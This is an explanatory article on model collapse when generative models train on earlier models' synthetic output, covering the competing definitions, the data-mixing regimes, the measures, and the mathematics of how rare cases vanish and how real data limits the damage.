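# Model collapse from training on synthetic data, and whether it could slow AI capability growth

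## What model collapse is and how it is measured

Model collapse is the gradual loss of fidelity to the original data that occurs when successive generative models train on earlier models' output. A generative model, such as an image generator or the language model behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from examples and produces new data resembling them. Researchers call a generative model's output synthetic data, and material from the original source, such as photographs or text written by people, real data. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, which contains a growing amount of synthetic text, so new models learn in part from old ones. Whether this could slow AI progress, accidentally or deliberately, depends a good deal on what "collapse" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

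### Learning a distribution

Suppose a café's last 1,000 receipts include 600 for coffee, 300 for tea, 90 for hot chocolate, and one each for ten other drinks, such as iced rooibos. These shares (60%, 30%, 9%, and 0.1% for each of the ten) form a probability distribution, which lists every possible outcome with its probability. The probabilities add up to one. A generative model of the café's trade is a program that has learned such a distribution from the receipts. Sampling from the model means generating invented receipts at random in those proportions, so about six in ten are for coffee. The ten drinks that were each ordered once make up the tail, the low-probability part of the distribution.

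No one could list the probability of every possible text, so a language model instead estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities. The tail of the model's distribution, where probabilities are low, includes rare names, minority dialects, obscure facts and unusual sentence structures.

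Suppose the café prints 1,000 invented receipts, throws the real ones away and fits a second model to the invented ones. The rooibos had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each receipt, so the probability that it appears on none of them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If it is missing, the second model gives it a share of zero, and no later model can produce it. On average, three or four of the ten oddities will disappear in this first round. In each round, a model trains and its output becomes the training data for the next model. Researchers call each round a generation.

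### The 2024 definition

The best-known definition of model collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper describes a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next, so that later models learn a distorted picture of reality. It separates two stages. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tail of the distribution, where the rare cases are. A model trained on café orders, for example, might stop producing orders for rooibos while coffee and tea keep roughly their old shares. In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. The café model would then produce almost nothing but coffee, or almost nothing but a less common drink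 such as hot chocolate.

Shumailov and colleagues trace the process to three sources of error that build up from one generation to the next. The main one, which they call statistical approximation error, comes from finite samples. It removed the rooibos in the example above, and it would vanish if the café could print infinitely many receipts. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it gets. Their example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps; in the café, it would be a program with room for only five drinks. Without the other errors, this one adds error only in the first generation. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias in the training algorithm or the choice of what the training rewards. A café program with room for every drink and unlimited receipts might still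 round small shares down.

Reducing one of these errors does not always help. A more expressive model may average out the noise in its training sample, but it may also fit that noise and reproduce it in the data used to train the next model.

Model collapse differs from three problems with older names. In mode collapse, best known from image generators, a model produces only a few of the kinds of things in its training data. This can happen within a single training run and without synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes catastrophic forgetting as the loss of earlier knowledge when a model trains on new tasks one after another, whereas model collapse comes from recycled data. Unlike model collapse, data poisoning requires an attacker who plants harmful examples.

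### Which data each generation sees

The café threw its real receipts away, and this matters enormously. Shumailov and colleagues allow for other choices in a general formula, in which the data for the next round are a mixture:

next data = α × (new model's output) + β × (previous generation's data) + γ × (original data)

The three weights add up to one. Setting α to 1 gives the café's procedure. Researchers have settled on a handful of regimes, and most disagreements about collapse arise because they assume different ones.

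| Regime | What each generation trains on | Share of real data |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Only the previous model's output | Zero from the second generation on |
| Accumulation | All earlier data, real and synthetic | 1/n at generation n, if every generation adds as much data as the original set |
| Fixed-budget training | A constant-size sample of everything accumulated so far | About 1/n, and the number of real examples shrinks as well |
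| Fresh data | Synthetic data plus new real data in every round | Stays above zero if the supply of new real data keeps pace |

Under accumulation, the café's hundredth model trains on 100,000 receipts, including all 1,000 real ones. Under fixed-budget training, it trains on 1,000 receipts sampled from those 100,000, about ten of them real. Real receipts make up about 1% of the training data in both cases, but the fixed-budget model has much less evidence about rare drinks.

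*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models' errors kept growing under replacement but mostly stayed bounded under accumulation. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that performance gradually worsened under fixed-budget training. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, gives a slightly different account of that regime, in which performance appears to stabilise but nobody had proved that it does. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse.

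The *Nature* paper is not entirely consistent about which regime resembles real training. Its opening diagram shows generated data joining the data from the previous step, as happens on the web, but its proofs use data from a single step only. Schaeffer and colleagues call replacement highly unrealistic, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They consider fixed-budget training perhaps more realistic than pure accumulation. Training sets have grown (Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three versions), but a developer who can train on only part of the web's data is still sampling from the accumulated data. People also keep writing, which adds fresh human data.

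### Measures of collapse

The commonest yardstick is test loss, a model's average prediction error on real data that it did not see in training. For a language model, every word of the test text contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

test loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wordᵢ)

perplexity = exp(test loss)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

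Test loss is an average, so it can stay nearly steady while a model gets much worse on rare cases. If the café's first model matches the true shares exactly, its perplexity on real receipts is 2.59. Suppose a later model gives each oddity a tenth of its true share and adds the difference to coffee's share. Its perplexity is 2.63, little more than 1% higher, although an iced rooibos now turns up once in 10,000 receipts instead of once in 1,000. On the oddities alone, perplexity has risen from 1,000 to 10,000. If the model gave any oddity a probability of exactly zero, test loss would be infinite, but language models normally avoid this by assigning every word at least a tiny probability. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk (the expected loss over the whole real distribution, which test loss estimates) from tail risk (the expected loss on rare cases only).

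Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse, using the original model to score text that later models write. When Shumailov and colleagues did this, they found that later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. These two changes move the average score in opposite directions, so researchers have reason to look at the whole histogram.

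Other metrics measure variety directly. For text, Xie and Hu recommend tracking entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more options, and the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). *SIGMA* (2026) also treats over-concentrated n-grams as a practical warning sign, because average quality scores can miss a loss of diversity. But a model can score well on variety and still predict real data poorly. A café model that gave all thirteen drinks equal shares would have the highest possible entropy and would never lose the rooibos, but its perplexity on real receipts would be 13, the same as guessing at random.

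For images, a common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares the averages and spreads of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images, and a lower score is better. FID combines fidelity and coverage in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall measures coverage as the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. A café model that prints only coffee has perfect precision, because coffee is a real order, but poor recall, because it leaves out the other orders.

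Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a case of this kind in a model that generates faces. Its test error rose much more slowly under accumulation than under replacement, and the faces still varied in major attributes such as gender. However, glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear, which the error curves alone would not have revealed.

### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer and colleagues manually reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Authors often left their definition implicit and sometimes switched definitions within a single paper. Three of the definitions concern test loss, four concern the shape of the distribution, and one concerns scaling laws, the regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's performance. *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats the list nearly word for word, so the list has some use outside the group that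 wrote it.

The table shows which claims a finding under each definition would support. Its last two columns apply the definitions to one toy problem from Schaeffer and colleagues, which consists of fitting a line to noisy points, generating new points from the fitted line with fresh noise, and fitting again.

| Definition of collapse | Claim that such a finding supports | Met under accumulation? | Met under replacement? |
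|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in test loss | The models become practically useless, provided the author says what counts as catastrophic | No | Yes |
| Any rise in test loss | Synthetic data cost something compared with real data alone; the cost may be tiny | Yes | Yes |
| Test loss grows without bound | The loop is unstable in the long run; the next few generations may still be fine | No | Yes |
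| Variance shrinks towards zero | Output ends in near-identical repeats, at some unstated date | No | No |
| The scaling law changes | Extra data no longer bring the improvement that real data would predict | Yes | Yes |
| Modes vanish or merge | Whole kinds of content go missing or blur into each other | No | No |
| The tail of the real data disappears | Models fail on rare cases, perhaps with common ones intact | No | No |
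| Hallucinated data appear | Models produce things that the real source never contained | No | No |

The same toy problem counts as collapse under four definitions when synthetic data replaces earlier data, and under two when data accumulates. The row of noes for tails and variance is only weak evidence that a language model would keep its spread, because the toy problem adds the same amount of noise in every round and so cannot lose its own.

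Researchers who accept the same measurements have still disagreed about whether a model collapsed, because some count any fall in quality as collapse and others count only a fall that continues. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained successive generations of an image model on faces. FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because quality had fallen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that accumulating data had avoided collapse, because quality had stopped falling.

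Schaeffer and colleagues find that the 2023 preprint of the *Nature* study also shifts between definitions of collapse. The preprint defines collapse by lost tails and blurred modes, then proves that the distance between a repeatedly refitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. Part of that distance comes from the curve's centre and part from its width. The width shrinks to nothing, but its part of the distance stays bounded, and the growth comes from the centre drifting away from its original position. (Schaeffer and colleagues write that the width's part goes to zero. It tends to a positive constant, but their argument still holds.) In the preprint's language-model experiment, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. The preprint counts that as collapse too, this time because the later models wrote text that the original model never would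 have.

These distinctions have practical consequences. Invented facts would be especially damaging to a search company. Losing the tail of the data does the most harm to minorities whose language or circumstances are rare in it, and it might barely change an average benchmark score. The catastrophic and scaling-law definitions matter most for the pace of AI progress, because they concern what developers gain from their data and computing power.

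Schaeffer and colleagues do not argue for a single definition, but they give a forecast for each group. They do not expect test loss to rise catastrophically or without bound in models that train on accumulating web data. They expect models to lose some tails and modes, though they do not know how many or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change. The forecast is not neutral, because it depends on their own judgement of which studies are realistic, and three of the four authors had also written papers defending accumulation. The largest gap, which they acknowledge, is that as far as they knew, no one had yet worked out how the choice between replacement, accumulation and other approaches affects anything other than test loss. A proof that accumulation keeps test loss bounded therefore does not show how much of the tail survives.

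## Theory: why repeated sampling and refitting loses rare cases

Replacement, in which the old data is discarded every round, is probably the least realistic regime, but mathematicians can work it out almost completely. Most of the proofs concern chance, which is enough on its own to eliminate rare cases. In large systems, how developers sample from a model and how the model learns probably matter more than chance.

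### How a rare outcome disappears

If an outcome has probability q, one sample misses it with probability 1 − q, and M independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−qM)

For the iced rooibos, with q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, this gives the 37% from the café example. The risk of losing an outcome depends only on qM, the expected number of copies in the sample. With three expected copies the risk is 5%, and with ten it is about one in 22,000. So a single round is a serious risk only for outcomes expected to appear a few times at most.

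Over many rounds, more common outcomes can also disappear, because their counts change randomly from one round to the next. A drink with ten receipts might have seven in the next round and four in the round after that. Each model is fitted only to the latest receipts, so the count has no tendency to return to ten. If it reaches zero, the drink cannot reappear in later rounds.

A family-tree argument gives the speed. Treat each new receipt as a copy of a randomly chosen receipt from the round before. A receipt then has one copy on average, and about a 37% chance of having none. Let s_k be the probability that a receipt still has descendants after k rounds. On average, s_(k−1) of its copies start a line that lasts the remaining k − 1 rounds, and the probability of at least one such copy is

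s_k = 1 − e^(−s_(k−1)), starting from s_0 = 1

This gives s_k = 0.63 after one round, 0.47 after two, 0.16 after ten and 0.02 after a hundred. For large k, s_k is close to 2/k. A drink with c receipts disappears within k rounds only if all c lines die out, which has probability (1 − s_k)^c.

| Copies in the original data | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
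| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 94% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically never | Practically never | 14% |

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved bounds based on the same recursion. Their main result is that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. By the recursion above, a word with ten occurrences has an even chance of lasting about 27 rounds, and a word with a hundred, about 290.

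The theory strictly applies only to words drawn independently of one another. Suresh and colleagues also tested it on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They started from Wikipedia text and generated a million tokens in every round. The theory predicted the number of surviving words well for these models too.

After enough rounds, the café serves only one drink. Chance moves a drink's share up or down, but the expected share in the next round equals the share in this one. At the end the share is either 0 or 1, so the probability of ending at 1 must equal the original share. Coffee has a 60% chance of being the last drink left, tea 30%, and iced rooibos 0.1%.

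The figure of 1 − q that Shumailov and colleagues give for losing an outcome is the probability of losing it eventually (99.9% for the rooibos), not in one generation. They also extend the argument to any model stored with finite precision, provided it can put all its probability on one output. Such a model has finitely many possible settings, and the only ones it can never leave are those that always produce the same output. It will therefore end up in one of those settings, but the argument doesn't establish how many generations that takes.

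Suresh and colleagues cite earlier bounds for a model with two possible outputs, in which the probability that both survive k rounds shrinks in proportion to (1 − 1/M)^k. Total collapse therefore takes on the order of M rounds, long after most of the rare outcomes have gone. In simulations for *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training each model on the output of several recent models, instead of only the latest, delayed total collapse but did not prevent it.

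### The same mathematics as genetic drift

Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population of fixed size replaces itself every generation, and each new member copies a gene from a random member of the previous generation. Rare variants die out by chance, even if they are harmless. Biologists call this process genetic drift. The café is exactly a Wright–Fisher population, with drinks as gene variants and receipts as individuals.

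Geneticists measure diversity by H, the probability that two random draws differ:

H = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Suppose someone draws two receipts from the new pile of M, putting the first one back before drawing the second. With probability 1/M they draw the same receipt twice, and the drinks must match. Otherwise they have two independent samples from the old model, which differ with probability H. So the expected diversity after one round is

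H_new = (1 − 1/M) × H_old

The café's diversity starts at H = 0.54 and takes about 693 rounds to fall by half. After ten rounds, H has fallen by about 1%, but the café has lost, on average, more than eight of its ten oddities, so a researcher who tracked only H would see almost no change.

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) simulated this process, and his results matched the formula to within 0.5%. He traces the comparison with drift to 2012, when Crutchfield and Whalen applied it to chains of learners that each infer a pattern from the previous one's output. Gilestro, a biologist, is the preprint's only author and discloses that AI models wrote the code and the first draft. These caveats matter for his measurements of real networks, discussed below, but not for the drift formula, which is textbook material.

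The comparison fits words better than pictures. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that an image generator works in a nearly continuous space, where it can still produce a combination of pixels it has never seen. Because no single picture goes extinct the way a word can, theorists usually model images with bell curves instead.

### A bell curve that wanders and narrows

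Suppose the weights of the café's muffins follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 100 grams and a standard deviation of 10 grams. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 100. The café generates M = 100 weights from this curve, calculates their mean and variance, uses those two numbers to define a new curve, and generates the next 100 weights from it.

The mean of 100 weights misses the true mean slightly, and the next round starts from the mistaken value. Each error has a variance equal to the current variance divided by M. Since the errors add up, after n rounds the position of the centre has a variance of

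(n/M) × original variance

After 100 rounds this equals the original variance, so the centre has moved by 10 grams in the root-mean-square sense.

The width changes by multiplication instead:

new variance = old variance × random factor

With the usual unbiased estimate, which divides by M − 1, each round multiplies the variance by a factor that averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about 14%. Because the changes multiply, equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance, a typical loss of about 1% per round. After 100 rounds, the typical variance is 36% of the original, and the corresponding standard deviation has fallen from 10 grams to about 6.

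The expected variance, however, stays the same, because it is an average over all possible runs and a few become wide enough to offset the narrowing of the others. After 100 rounds, about one run in four still has more variance than it began with. After 1,000 rounds, only about one in 80 does, and the typical variance is 0.004% of the original. As the number of rounds grows, the variance of a run tends to zero with probability one.

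If the café divides by M instead of M − 1 when it estimates the variance, even the average variance across runs shrinks. Each round multiplies it by 1 − 1/M, the same factor as in genetic drift. Dividing by M − 1 keeps that average from shrinking, but this helps the café little because it has only one run.

Shumailov and colleagues proved a more general version for data with many dimensions, in which the original data need not follow a bell curve. In it, the expected squared distance from the original grows without limit, which they describe as the model diverging arbitrarily far. This is true of the average over runs, but Suresh and colleagues show that for the one-dimensional bell curve, the centre in each run settles at a finite value, because its steps shrink as the curve narrows. The unlimited growth again comes from the few runs that stay wide.

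Suresh and colleagues also put a limit on how long the narrowing can take. If σ is the original standard deviation, the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds some value ε after k rounds is at most

(σ/ε) × e^(−k/(4M − 1))

With M = 100, this formula gives about 2,100 rounds as enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value. A direct calculation for the same case gives roughly 1,300. Both figures grow in proportion to M, so a model that trains on a million samples per round would take about ten thousand times as long.

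### Sampling that favours likely outcomes

So far, the café has generated receipts in exactly the proportions that its model learned. Developers often do not. Most language models have a temperature setting, T, which changes the probabilities before the model picks its next token. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, write the change as

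new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 makes likely outcomes more likely, which tends to make text more predictable and less error-prone. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together.

Take a model that chooses between two phrasings, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. The odds are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.9, the formula raises the odds to the power of 1/0.9, which makes them about 11.5 to 1, and the rarer phrasing drops to 8%. Now let the next model learn these new proportions perfectly, from unlimited data, and generate at the same temperature. After ten generations the exponent is (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.87:

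odds = 9^2.87 ≈ 545 to 1

The rare phrasing has fallen from 10% to about 0.2%. After twenty generations it is down to about one in 70 million. This calculation assumes no sampling error or learning error, so a larger sample would not have prevented the decline.

Raising the temperature above 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it erases the difference between common and rare phrasings. At 1.1, the rare phrasing climbs to 30% in ten generations and would continue towards 50%. Marchi and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a few outputs crowd out the rest at temperatures below 1, while the outputs that survive become equally likely at temperatures above 1. This happens even when generated data is added to the original dataset instead of replacing it, unless enough outside data keeps coming in. Their theorem establishes the end point but not how quickly models reach it, and the change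 slows as the dataset grows.

Other common settings cut off the tail. With top-k sampling, a model chooses only among the k most likely tokens. With top-p sampling, it chooses only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Xie and Hu warn that small values of k or p remove rare events from the next training set. In the café, coffee, tea and hot chocolate together make up 99% of orders, so top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove all ten oddities in the first round, however many receipts the café printed.

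### Which mechanism matters at scale

How much damage chance does depends on M, which is very large in commercial training. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. If each token were an independent sample, diversity would take about 1.4 trillion generations to halve, and a word that occurred 1,000 times would have a 50% chance of surviving for about 2,900 generations.

A temperature of 0.9 lowers an outcome's share from 10% to 8% in one generation, whether M is 1,000 or 2 trillion. Chance typically moves the share by about one percentage point if M is 1,000, and by about 0.00002 points if M is 2 trillion.

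With more training data, the cases at risk of being lost are rarer, but they still exist. Even the largest training set includes some cases that appear only once, and each has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round of replacement.

Tokens are also far from independent. The name of a village might appear fifty times in one article and nowhere else. If a model either writes an article about that village or does not, the fifty mentions are really one sample. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview whole households, estimate an effective sample size:

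effective M = M / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the size of each cluster and ρ measures how alike its members are. With texts of 1,000 tokens and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, 2 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 20 billion independent tokens, which is still plenty for common words. But a dialect that appears in only twenty documents has roughly twenty independent copies, not twenty thousand, and an even chance of disappearing within about 55 generations.

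Imperfect learning is the other mechanism that more data does not necessarily remove. Gilestro trained several small networks through the same loop and compared them with pure drift. Networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items absent from their training data, and they collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. An image network instead concentrated on its most common outputs, as if it were sampling at a temperature below 1. It collapsed faster than drift predicts, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

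Even a model that has learned its training data perfectly can generate flawed data if its sampling method is flawed. A diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so the program usually stops slightly early and leaves a trace of noise in the output. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies what happens when this noise gets into the next training set.

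In one analysis that assumed perfect learning and a fixed fraction α of fresh real data in every round, the models still moved away from the original data and converged to a mixture of blurred copies of it. A share α of the mixture has gone through one round of blurring, a share α(1 − α) has gone through two, and so on. With 10% fresh data, the average is ten rounds. Fine detail is degraded most, as in repeated photocopying.

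Unlike sampling error, this flaw has a simple remedy, at least in theory. Khelifa and colleagues proved that if the program stops a little later in each generation, so the leftover noise shrinks towards zero, the accumulated damage eventually goes away. Developers can likewise generate training data at a temperature of 1. They therefore have the most control over the mechanisms that matter most at scale.

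### Forecasting the loss of a rare mode

Drift formulas cannot predict how a particular network will behave, and running many long chains of models is expensive. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to forecast the outcome without running every chain. Each model trained on 128 examples, a mix of fresh real data and the previous model's output. They estimated how likely a rare group's most typical examples were to fall below half their proper share after six rounds.

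Their method splits each round into two parts. They calculate exactly how likely each possible number of rare examples is to reach the next training set. To measure how a network responds to a given number of rare examples, they train many separate networks for one generation each. They then chain the two parts together six times to produce the forecast.

The forecast was tested on ten kinds of model with simple two-dimensional data. For nine of them, the forecast risk was off by between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic way of generating samples, the error was 16.4 points. That model's output changed qualitatively over the rounds, and by the sixth round 47% of its samples on the rare side were outliers. Stopping the sampling process early reduced the error to 4.9 points.

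The method also worked on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare group. In one test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the generated images before feeding them back. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than 20% of the images as bags, in line with their original 20% share. However, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had caused some T-shirts to be classified as bags and made the real bags less typical, so counting bags would not have revealed the problem.

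For that setting, the forecast risk was 34.6% and the observed risk was 35.4%. Reusing measurements from models trained without the noise gave a forecast of only 8.8%, so the measurements need to be repeated when the generating process changes. The method also needs slightly more than the title suggests, since the starting models come from short trial chains of up to five rounds. And with 128 examples a round, a group with a 5% share has only six or seven members in the training set, so chance matters far more than it would in a training run with trillions of tokens.

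### Assumptions behind the proofs

Most of the exact results above assume independent samples, a constant M and full replacement. Suresh and colleagues call their distributions almost toy-like. Changing even one assumption can change the answer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, for example, allows the number of samples to vary between rounds. If the café doubled its muffin sample every round, the variance of the centre would never exceed twice the variance from one round at the original size, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2.

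The claim that a missing outcome can never return also assumes that the model copies frequencies exactly. Language models give every token some probability, so a lost word can come back, though it may not come back at the right rate. Gilestro found that a network can keep every kind of output and still get the proportions wrong. Counting only how many kinds remain understates the damage to such a network.

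The drift proofs don't include a person or program that throws out bad samples, though real data pipelines usually do. A filter that removes repetitive text could protect the tail, while one that prefers typical text would shrink it, as sampling at a low temperature does.

The theorems about inevitable collapse describe an unlimited number of generations, so they are compatible with no visible change in the first five. But a low temperature or a narrow top-p setting can remove rare cases in one generation that chance alone would take thousands to remove. Real systems can therefore lose rare cases faster or slower than the drift rates, which assume that each generation samples from the model without distortion and that nobody filters the output.

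## Theory: how much real data prevents collapse

Many of the results above change if the café keeps its real receipts or adds a few new ones in every round. Theorists have proved this in several settings. Some proofs, including that of the best-known theorem, establish only that the error stays below a fixed limit, however long the loop runs. Others establish that it falls to zero as data comes in. Neither result means that a model learns as fast as it would from real data alone, which is what matters most to a developer.

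### Keeping the original data

In the muffin example, with batches of 100, we assume for now that the café always gets the spread right and estimates only the average weight. Each round under replacement still adds a sampling error with a variance of 1 square gram, so the total error variance is n square grams by the nth model.

Under accumulation, the café pools each new batch with all the earlier ones. Let A_n be the average of the pool after n batches. The café generates batch n around the previous average, so the batch itself averages A_(n−1) + e_n, where e_n is its sampling error. The n − 1 older batches average A_(n−1) as well. Pooling them gives

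A_n = [(n − 1) × A_(n−1) + A_(n−1) + e_n] / n = A_(n−1) + e_n/n

The new error counts for only 1/n, because one batch is 1/n of the pool. Variance depends on the square of that weight, so the variance of the nth estimate is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

Over ten generations, the terms shrink from 1 to 0.250, 0.111 and eventually 0.010, and they add up to 1.55, compared with 10 under replacement. The typical error is 1.2 grams instead of 3.2. With more generations, the sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645.

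Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. With T examples per round and random noise of variance σ² in the numbers to be predicted, the error that the nth model adds to the unavoidable noise is

replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²)

The replacement formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. In both cases, every generation reuses the original inputs, and the model generates only the answers. A language model has to generate everything, so this is a fairly easy test.

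Accumulation helps partly because it keeps the old data, not only because it makes the training set larger. Suppose the café throws the old muffins away but generates n × 100 new ones in round n, so that its training set is as large as under accumulation. The variance is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. It reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and grows without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of n.

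*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including averages, medians and logistic regression (which predicts a yes or no). When the dataset in each round is large, these models all behave like linear regression, so the same factor of 1.645 applies to them.

Accumulating data keeps the café's variance below 1.645, but the variance would have stayed at 1 if the café had stopped after its first model. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learner who uses only the first batch does better than one who pools everything. After ten rounds, the accumulating café has ten times as much data as it started with but a worse estimate. If all ten batches had been real muffins, the variance would have fallen to 0.1.

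### A few real examples in every round

Now go back to replacement, but let a share r of every batch be newly baked real muffins. The café again estimates the spread as well as the average, dividing by M. Let V be the variance of real muffins and v the variance in the current model. If the café's estimate of the average stayed correct, the next model's expected variance would be

v_new = (1 − 1/M) × [(1 − r) × v + r × V]

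With 10% real muffins and M = 100, this becomes 0.891v + 0.099V. The variance stops changing when v = 0.099V/0.109, which is 91% of the original. Without real muffins, the variance would shrink by 1% every round.

The average also drifts, which raises the figure to about 95%, because generated muffins centred on the wrong weight widen the mixture. The drift levels off at a typical error of about 2.2 grams. More rounds do not reduce this error, because each round discards the earlier real muffins along with the generated ones.

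Solving the same equation for any r and M gives

v/V = k/(k + 1), where k = r × (M − 1)

For large batches, k is practically the number of real muffins per round. By this formula, ten real muffins keep the variance at about 91%, and one would keep it at about half, whether the batch has a hundred muffins or a million. Each real muffin counts for less in a larger batch, but the sampling error shrinks in the same proportion.

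Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, proved a much more general version of this for exponential families, the class of simple models that includes bell curves and the café's list of drinks. In every round, the model trains on M generated examples and m outside ones. For large M, its parameters θ keep moving, and over the long run the probability of finding them at a given setting is proportional to

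exp(−2m × D(θ))

Here D(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ describes the source of the outside data. If m is zero, the formula no longer favours parameters close to that source, and the model collapses. The formula does not contain M. Jangjoo and colleagues ran a simulation with ten magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, for ten million rounds, and found that one outside example per round was enough to prevent collapse.

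Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* reported the finding, published in *Physical Review Letters*, that a single real data point prevented collapse "entirely". This is true of the simple models in the study, but only if a real data point is added in every round, and a model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. If the café mixed one real receipt into each batch of 1,000, the formula implies that coffee's share would average 60% but typically stray from that by 28 percentage points. The iced rooibos would be missing about 99% of the time, returning when a real receipt happened to include one and then usually dying out again.

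Jangjoo and colleagues also tried regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values. It prevented collapse in the spin model without any outside data, but failed in a model of counts, where adding one outside example per round still prevented collapse. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes.

### Two conditions for more general models

Bell curves and spins are simple enough to solve exactly. For more complicated generators, theorists look for conditions under which repeated training is safe. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, considered models that retrain on a mixture of real data and the latest model's output. They proved that the process is stable near a good solution if

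λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1

In this formula, λ is the number of synthetic examples per real one, and ε is the gap between the real data and the best model that training on real data could produce. L describes how much the shape of the training objective can change from one example to another, and α describes how sharply the objective singles out the best parameters. If the model can match the real data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition only requires real examples to outnumber synthetic ones. If Lε/α is 0.25, λ must be below 0.8, so at least 56% of the data must be real.

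Real loops may tolerate much more synthetic data than this, because the condition is sufficient but, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge, may not be necessary. The muffin loop stabilises with nine generated muffins for every real one. The more useful lesson is probably that the starting model matters, since the theorem guarantees that mixing in real data will stabilise training only for a model that is already good.

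Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied accumulation without any new real data. Their models, like most language models in pretraining, learn by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Dey and Donoho's result holds for a fixed number of generations as the dataset in each one grows, so the real share of the data does not shrink towards zero, whereas Barzilai and Shamir let it shrink. They proved that, with n examples per generation, every model's error is at most proportional to 1/√n, with high probability. The bound is the same for the tenth generation and the millionth, when only one example in a million is real.

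For this to hold, n must grow with the planned number of generations, but only slowly. In a one-parameter model, going from ten generations to a million raises the n required at 95% confidence by a factor of about 135. The error goes to zero as n goes to infinity, but not if n stays fixed while the generations continue.

The theorem also requires that small changes in the model's parameters have smooth, limited effects on its probabilities, and that the data be informative about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir constructed models that violate these conditions and collapse even when data accumulates. In one construction, for any chosen sample size n, the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even though half of its training data is real. In another, more data per generation delays the collapse, but the delay can be made arbitrarily small. Both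 kinds of model would learn well from real data alone.

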